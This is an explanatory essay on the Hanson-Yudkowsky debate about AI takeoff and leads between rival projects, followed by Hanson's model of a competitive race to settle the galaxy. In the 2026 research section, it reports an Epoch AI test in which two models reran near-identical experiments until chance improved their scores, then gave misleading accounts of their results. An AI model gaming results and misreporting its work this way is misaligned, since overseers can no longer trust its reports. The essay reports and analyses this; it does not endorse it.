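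Hanson's favorite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools, then using those tools to build even better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the first mouse, working hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never came close to dominating anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He thought Engelbart had failed because a better mouse does little to make its inventor smarter, so the team's inventions only slightly improved its own ability.

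### Rival emulation projects

In "Emulations Go Foom," Hanson then took the case he understood best, the copied brains of the Spectrum article, and asked how far ahead the first successful project would be.

Exclusive rights to a brain emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build one once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. Eventually one would make an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, and the news would bring its rivals enormous investment. He could not imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so the rivals would not have to start over, and he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

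The first brain emulation might still cost too much to be useful. The team would look for ways to simplify it, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected the cost to fall easily by several factors of ten, then more slowly through thousands of small improvements. Different teams might be the first to emulate a brain, to sell copies and to make them really cheap. Selling copies would risk leaks, but the money would be hard to resist. The winners might earn trillions, and their country might dominate the world as Britain once did, without taking it over.

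The post calls the emulations "bots". In the comments, Hanson suggested "ems" instead, and Yudkowsky agreed, though he asked what was wrong with "uploads".

Hanson's argument depends heavily on information leaking between competitors. He accepted that life gained a vast lead over nonlife, and humans over other animals, but he thought this was because information could not cross those boundaries. Chimpanzees, for example, can't copy human ideas. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because other people could copy their farms and factories, and he expected information to leak from em projects in the same way.

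Shulman thought ems would make it easier to keep secrets. A project could scan its most capable and loyal members, turning a few thousand engineers into millions who all started with the same aims. If the copies' loyalties drifted, the project could restore them from saved versions. Shulman also expected any government that understood the stakes to seize a private project. He thought a national project could then create a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Hanson answered that even twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and he compared Shulman's comments to "crazy paranoid rants". But Hanson's own Spectrum article suggests that most ems might be copies of a few very docile people, who would presumably be easier to control than ideologues.

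### Shulman's model

Shulman put the economic part of his argument into a small model. A project has a stock of knowledge about em design, *s*, which he measures in researcher-years of work. It has an amount of hardware, *h*, and each unit of hardware can run *e* em researchers. More knowledge makes ems cheaper to run, so *e* depends on *s*. If ems do all the research, knowledge grows at the rate

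d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Shulman did not choose a formula for *e*. The simplest choice is to make it proportional to knowledge, so that *e* = *ks* for some constant *k*. Then knowledge grows exponentially:

*s*(*t*) = *s*(0) × exp(*hkt*), with a doubling time of ln 2 / (*hk*)

Ten times the hardware therefore cuts the doubling time to a tenth. Suppose a project's knowledge doubles every year until a government gives it ten times as many computers. Its knowledge then doubles about every five weeks. In the year it takes a rival with the original amount of hardware to double its knowledge once, the project doubles its own ten times, a 1,024-fold increase.

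Other formulas for *e* give very different futures. If *e* grows with the square root of *s*, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If *e* grows with the square of *s*, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date, as output does in Roodman's model of economic history. In all these cases, ten times the hardware takes the project through the same stages ten times as fast. Shulman is therefore right that a large block of computers could turn years into weeks. But whether growth slows or explodes depends on *e*, not on the amount of hardware, and neither he nor Hanson had data on the shape of *e*.

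The model also assumes that a researcher-year counts the same however many researchers work at once. A million ems waiting a year for the result of one experiment would add a million researcher-years to *s* but produce very little knowledge.

Hanson made a different objection, that although cheap ems would make the leader rich, anyone with wealth can pay for research, including the leader's rivals. Yudkowsky replied that whoever had the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research, and Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost. Yudkowsky still thought that the leader would get its em researchers wholesale while everyone else paid retail, and that this advantage would keep growing. Hanson explained that a firm that uses an em in its own laboratory gives up the rent another firm would have paid, so the em really costs the market price. He added that if supplying yourself at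 cost were a big advantage, companies would form large cooperatives to get it, but conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms.

This works if the leader rents out its ems, because rivals can then hire the same researchers at the same price, but it works much less well if the leader keeps them all. Shulman expected the leader to keep them for a while, since selling ems would risk losing control of the design, and a secret design would earn far more from research than money alone could. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed, but money can't buy a design that nobody will sell. The disagreement is therefore about how long the leader could keep its design secret, and how long it would want to.

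### Faster research in 2026

The AI that arrived took the form of language models, which developers train on huge amounts of data rather than copy from a brain or code by hand. Developers sell access to these models and use them in their own research. How much the models speed up that research is evidence about the speed of a takeoff, but by itself it is little evidence about whether one project would get far ahead of the others.

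In September 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says its agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). By November, when OpenAI published a follow-up also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents were completing 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours on their own, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

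So a feedback loop of the kind Yudkowsky described now exists, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agents' work because research has many possible bottlenecks. The agents' abilities are also uneven. According to Udinmwen, they succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

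METR, which evaluates AI models, measured speed more directly in a small experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The researchers gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them a newer or an older model from Anthropic. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast, though on only one task.

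Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two leading models 3,000 hours of processor time each. Their task was to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training. The other, Fable 5, achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both gave misleading accounts of their results. Newer models that already knew the human method still could not fully match it. In Shulman's terms, copying these models would add many researcher-years but not much efficiency.

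Forecasts of a fast takeoff often extrapolate from the length of tasks that AI can complete on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to distrust the extrapolations, but not to expect slow progress. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast", and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

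### Small leads, so far

Gaps between developers are evidence about concentration. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its lag behind the best closed model shows how long an ability stays exclusive. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time between the release of each open model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score on a common index.

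| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January on its own index. These figures may understate the lag. Raschka notes that closed developers could have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

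Even the longer lags are within the year or so that Hanson allowed for the leading em project's lead. AI know-how has spread much as industrial know-how did, and Hanson forecast this better than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that leads below his threshold are weak evidence about leads above it.

The lags also matter more as growth speeds up. If a leader and its followers all double their output every 15 years, a 93-day lead puts the leader about 1 percent ahead. If they doubled every month, the same lead would give the leader about eight times its followers' output, and if they doubled every week, about 10,000 times. With monthly doubling, a full year's lead would give it 4,096 times their output. Hanson could reply that no project grows that fast alone, because it needs suppliers, customers and other people's ideas, and that growth would still be slow when the first em appeared.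 His case for small leads therefore depends both on leaks and on the technology spreading before the growth it causes becomes very fast.

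## Why would a race to settle the galaxy produce hard and frugal lives?

"The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier" assumes that after a million years everyone has the same technology. Settlers racing outward from Earth can then get ahead only by behaving differently, and Hanson argues that the race would favor those who spend nothing on comfort. Their lives would be "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries, after scrapple, a dish made from pig leftovers.

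Hanson gives this picture modest odds, and he applies it only to the physical lives of settlers near the front of the wave. He doesn't try to guess their art, their languages or what kinds of minds they have.

### What Hanson assumes

An oasis, in Hanson's terms, is a concentrated source of useful resources, such as a star or a comet. A seed is the craft that settles it, perhaps as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. Once it lands, it builds mines, factories and power plants, and eventually launches more seeds. Five assumptions carry most of the argument:

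- Technology has stopped improving, and nearly everyone has it.
- Nothing travels faster than light.
- Settled oases are easy to defend. Defending even a moderately developed one costs much less than invading it.
- Neighboring oases gain little by working together.
- Central control fails once enough settlers with varied aims are far enough away.

Hanson's fourth assumption is that oases have no advantage of scale. This rules out a pattern often seen in history, where people living far behind a frontier outcompeted the people on it because big cities and big markets are productive.

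The fifth sets a deadline for controlling settlers. While the economy near Earth is still growing fast, people there can send richer and more advanced ships after anyone who leaves against their wishes. When growth slows, that gets harder, and threats or rewards sent from the center may never catch up with settlers who keep moving. Hanson writes that competition could then no longer be contained.

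### How the race selects its winners

Suppose settlers differ in how long they stay at an oasis before launching seeds, and their descendants tend to make the same choice. The first seed to reach an oasis keeps it. In each generation, settlers who launch sooner claim more of the empty oases, so the others' seeds increasingly arrive at occupied ones. After enough generations, everyone at the leading edge descends from the settlers who launched soonest. This happens even if nobody wants it and most settlers dislike it.

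The mathematics comes from an earlier working paper. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, writes the time between one landing and the next as

T = s + δ + x/v

where s is the stay at an oasis, δ is the time a seed needs to stop, x is the distance it flies and v is its speed. The settlers advance at an average speed of x/T. Hanson gives no figures, so the ones below are invented for illustration. They assume hops of 10 light-years and ignore the stopping time.

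| Strategy | Years per generation | Average speed (fraction of light speed) | Light-years covered in 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-year stay, flight at half light speed | 100 | 0.100 | 10,000 |
| 70-year stay, same flight | 90 | 0.111 | 11,111 |
| 80-year stay, flight at 0.9 of light speed | 91 | 0.110 | 10,976 |
| First strategy, with growth 1 percent slower | 100.8 | 0.099 | 9,920 |

Leaving ten years earlier puts the second group about 1,100 light-years ahead of the first, a slightly larger gain than from nearly doubling the speed of flight. The last row shows why the winners are frugal. If a colony spends a little on comforts and so grows 1 percent more slowly, it needs almost 81 years to reach the size it would have reached in 80. After 100,000 years, its descendants are 80 light-years, or eight hops, behind, and other settlers have long since taken the oases ahead of them.

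Settlers can't simply leave at once, because most seeds die on the way and a young colony can afford only a few. If a colony has resources R after its stay, each seed costs C, and it takes A launches for one seed to survive, then the expected number of survivors is

G = R / (C × A)

The leading edge moves at the highest speed, x/T, at which G, the average number of seeds that survive from each oasis, is at least 1. At that speed G is exactly 1, however many seeds each oasis launches. If more survived, some settlers could leave a little earlier or aim a little farther without dying out, and they would pull ahead. Hanson compares this to plants, which scatter thousands of seeds and on average replace themselves once.

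Tough seeds are therefore extremely valuable. If the danger is the same for every light-year of the trip, halving it reduces the number of launches needed for one survivor to its square root. If that takes a trillion ordinary seeds, it would take only a million seeds that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

Hanson uses five functions for the general case. The oasis function gives the location and type of oases, and the growth function gives a colony's resources after a given time at an oasis. The cost function gives the resources needed to make a seed with particular features. The mortality function gives the rate at which seeds fail in flight, and the targeting function gives a seed's chance of winning and holding an oasis in a region that is filling up.

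Hanson's model has two equations. In the flow equation, oases fill up at the rate that seeds successfully arrive. In the strategy equation, the value of a new colony equals the expected value of the daughter colonies it will found if it makes the best choice of when to launch, how many seeds to send, and how far and fast to send them. That choice depends on how crowded the next region will be, and the crowding depends on what every colony chooses, so Hanson has to solve the two equations together. He has done so only in simplified cases, such as a single resource and evenly spread oases.

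### At the edge, behind it and far behind

At the leading edge, colonies grow as fast as they can and ignore what happens to the oasis afterwards. The settlers use nearly identical strategies, though Hanson suspects that tiny differences would matter greatly to their sense of identity and status. They accept high risks, since losing one seed makes little difference across a wide front. Hanson thinks they could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives, as many poor people have throughout history.

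Most settlers eventually have some bad luck and fall behind. In an intense race, the survivors are those who never give up, so settlers behind the leading edge take wild gambles on catching up. With the best oases already gone, these settlers stay longer at poorer ones, launch more seeds over shorter distances, and spend more on scouting and fighting. Groups of relatives might also cooperate along a narrow path through space, keeping outsiders away and ensuring that no two of their seeds aim for the same oasis.

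Hanson changed his mind about what lies far behind the frontier. In 1998 he compared the colonization wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The few settlers left in its wake would be in a hurry to leave. In the 2008 chapter he points out that a colony can leave a few settlers behind without slowing down much. Even if this is rare, those settlers could refill the whole region, and they could keep it because oases are easy to defend. Selection acts only weakly on what they do, so their habits could be almost anything, and some might build mansions and giant sculptures. Hard lives are therefore confined to a moving shell that eventually encloses most of the settled galaxy.

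This change makes the theory worse at explaining why we see no aliens, which was its purpose when Hanson announced *Burning the Cosmic Commons* in March 1998. One survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 percent of each star's light. If a wave of colonists had passed long ago and left almost nobody behind, Earth could be an overlooked oasis in a quiet region. But if stragglers refill the region, it shouldn't be quiet, and in 2008 Hanson could suggest only that the stragglers might be hiding from powerful weapons.

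In 2021 Hanson and three colleagues published a different explanation for why we see no aliens, the "grabby aliens" model. In this model, expanding civilizations visibly change the space they occupy and prevent newcomers like us from arising there, and we see none because none has come close enough yet. On his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he links the model to his estimate of the "Great Filter", whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to produce an expanding civilization. Under the model, humans might meet such aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. This fits the chapter's assumption that no aliens will interfere within a million years. But the model doesn't test the chapter's main idea, because Hanson and his colleagues estimate the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no aliens, rather than deriving it from competition among settlers.

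### A reason for global rules?

The argument soon entered Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky. Shulman had said that one reason for an em project to take control was to avoid a likely alternative, "burning the cosmic commons" and very unequal access to the future. Hanson quoted this in "Total Tech Wars", posted on November 29, 2008. He replied that people can see any big technology as a total war, in which each side refuses to share or to tolerate dissent, and that such a war exists as soon as a large group believes in it. He wanted em firms to seek profits and come to depend on each other instead.

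Yudkowsky answered the next day in "Singletons Rule OK". He thought the technology, not how people talked about it, determined whether the winner could take everything. He also found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". Many independent powers would waste resources deterring one another, and without property rights in space they would race to burn the commons. Here he cited both of Hanson's works on colonization. His singleton could be something like a galactic operating system whose most basic settings need an 80 percent vote to change; it did not have to be a dictator or an AI. Such rules could also stop someone from torturing captive minds in a remote star system.

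At the end of the chapter, Hanson says that he is neither praising nor criticizing this future, and that his feelings about it would depend on the realistic alternatives. In an exchange with Yudkowsky below the post, he agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose its kind, but he feared the war that creating one might require. If a project announces that its AI will take over the world, others have reason to attack it, even if the AI could never have succeeded.

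The chapter supports Yudkowsky on one important point, that any rules have to be in place before the settlers scatter. But he took more from it than it contains. He wrote that "the vast majority of all agents" would degenerate into frontier replicators, while Hanson claimed only a 5 percent chance that the scenario would apply to 5 percent of our descendants, and expected varied, well-developed societies behind the frontier. The 1998 paper, in which the region behind the frontier is burned out, is closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

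On December 9, in "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson tried to describe the deeper difference between his view and Yudkowsky's. Hanson thought "a vast historical machine of impersonal competitive forces" shapes what people can do, believe and value, and will continue to. He thought Yudkowsky pictured a few geniuses making a godlike AI that would forever love whatever they told it to love. Yudkowsky rejected this summary and asked what would be good about Hanson's future if almost nobody in it valued what we value. Hanson said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wants it to be. He could accept, for example, ems being only mildly upset at dying because other recent copies of them survive.

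This doesn't really answer the question. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk on the AI researcher Beren Millidge's website, gives a better answer by tracing human values to the same harsh competition that produced all complex life. If competition made creatures who love their friends, it doesn't necessarily destroy everything worth having. But people evolved in groups whose members needed each other, and Hanson expects settlers at the leading edge to have little to do with their neighbors. The argument is more convincing behind the edge, where cooperation is an advantage.

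### Would there be enough generations?

Selection needs many generations, so colonists must spread in short hops. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) makes this point about Hanson's model and contrasts it with Sandberg's earlier work, in which probes fly directly to distant galaxies and competition has few generations to act on.

In the invented example above, settlers who hop take 100,000 years to cover 10,000 light-years, while a seed flying straight there at half light speed takes 20,000. Hopping therefore wins only if long flights almost always fail. If half of all seeds die every 10 light-years, practically none will survive the trip. If only one in a thousand dies over each 10 light-years, 37 percent will arrive, and nobody needs to stop on the way. Hanson rules out reliable voyages of a million light-years, about ten times the width of the galaxy, but a much shorter range would be enough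 to settle it in a few jumps.

Nobody knows which case is right. Sandberg finds that large objects such as asteroids pose a negligible risk, and that dust is a greater danger to small probes. He also finds that the danger is modest up to a fairly sharp threshold of distance or speed and rises rapidly beyond it, but the threshold depends on the probe's design. Energy is unlikely to be the obstacle. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small craft to every star in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

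If long flights work, the result depends mostly on who starts first and with how many resources. Sandberg calculates that when two groups can see each other's plans, the richer one can claim everything, because it can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that a first mover could begin before anyone was able to intercept its ships. This is probably the most serious weakness in Hanson's argument, because selection would have almost no chance to act if the galaxy were settled in two or three jumps.

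### Could the first settlers bind the rest?

Hanson considers, as an extreme case, a government that makes every settler enforce one standard personality on neighbors, descendants and future selves. This looks less extreme now that Forethought has described how a government could give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the AI in many places, and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted. If every seed carried such an AI, the rules would travel with the settlers, and the government would not need to send threats after them.

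The same technology could also intensify the race. Selection works only if descendants resemble their ancestors, and Hanson lists stable personalities among his conditions. If every seed carries the same fixed goals, there is nothing to select. But if two rival groups each fix their own goals, the faster group keeps its advantage in every generation, and the slower one can't change to catch up. Binding later settlers therefore prevents the race only if the founders first agree among themselves, or if one group launches all the early seeds.

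Agreement may be hard even on Mars, which a message from Earth reaches in minutes, compared with more than four years for the nearest star. Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, expects different national, commercial and scientific bodies to run separate settlements there. Charters written before departure could settle how each settlement governs itself, but would leave open how the settlements deal with each other.

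The lack of rules might also end the wave early. In the forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) argues that with enough independent star systems, someone will eventually cause a disaster that spreads across the galaxy, for instance with self-replicating machines. Hanson assumes that our descendants survive. If JordanStone is right, an uncoordinated race might not last long enough for selection to shape the settlers.

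Other recent work gives reasons to doubt that settlers would want to race. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) presents interstellar expansion as a rational way to spread risk and preserve knowledge, which machines could do quietly and without an empire. Hanson can answer that a few settlers who want more are enough to start a race, because their descendants will be the ones at the frontier. He cites a 1984 computer simulation by William Bainbridge in which selection appeared even over fairly small distances. A newer simulation, *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone* (2026), can't help settle the question because its agents all share the same goals and don't compete or evolve.

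### Can patient settlers keep up?

Settlers who care about something other than speed can also race as hard as anyone and enjoy the resources later, because an instruction to settle down after falling far behind adds almost nothing to a seed's weight. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this idea to separate two problems that people often confuse. In the first, every settler wants to use the galaxy for something, so they all lose if they burn it up in a race, and they share an interest in agreeing to slow down. In the second, some settlers are like locusts and want only to expand. No agreement can satisfy them, and they may gain a small advantage by burning resources that others would rather keep.

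The size of that advantage depends on defense and on physics that nobody has worked out in enough detail. Sandberg argues that invasion wouldn't be worthwhile, because defenders could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, but he makes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources. Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people tell him that defenders will win in space. If defenders do win, patient settlers can keep whatever they reach first, and the hardship at the edge would be a temporary part of getting there. Otherwise, patient settlers would have to go on building weapons long after the frontier had moved past them.
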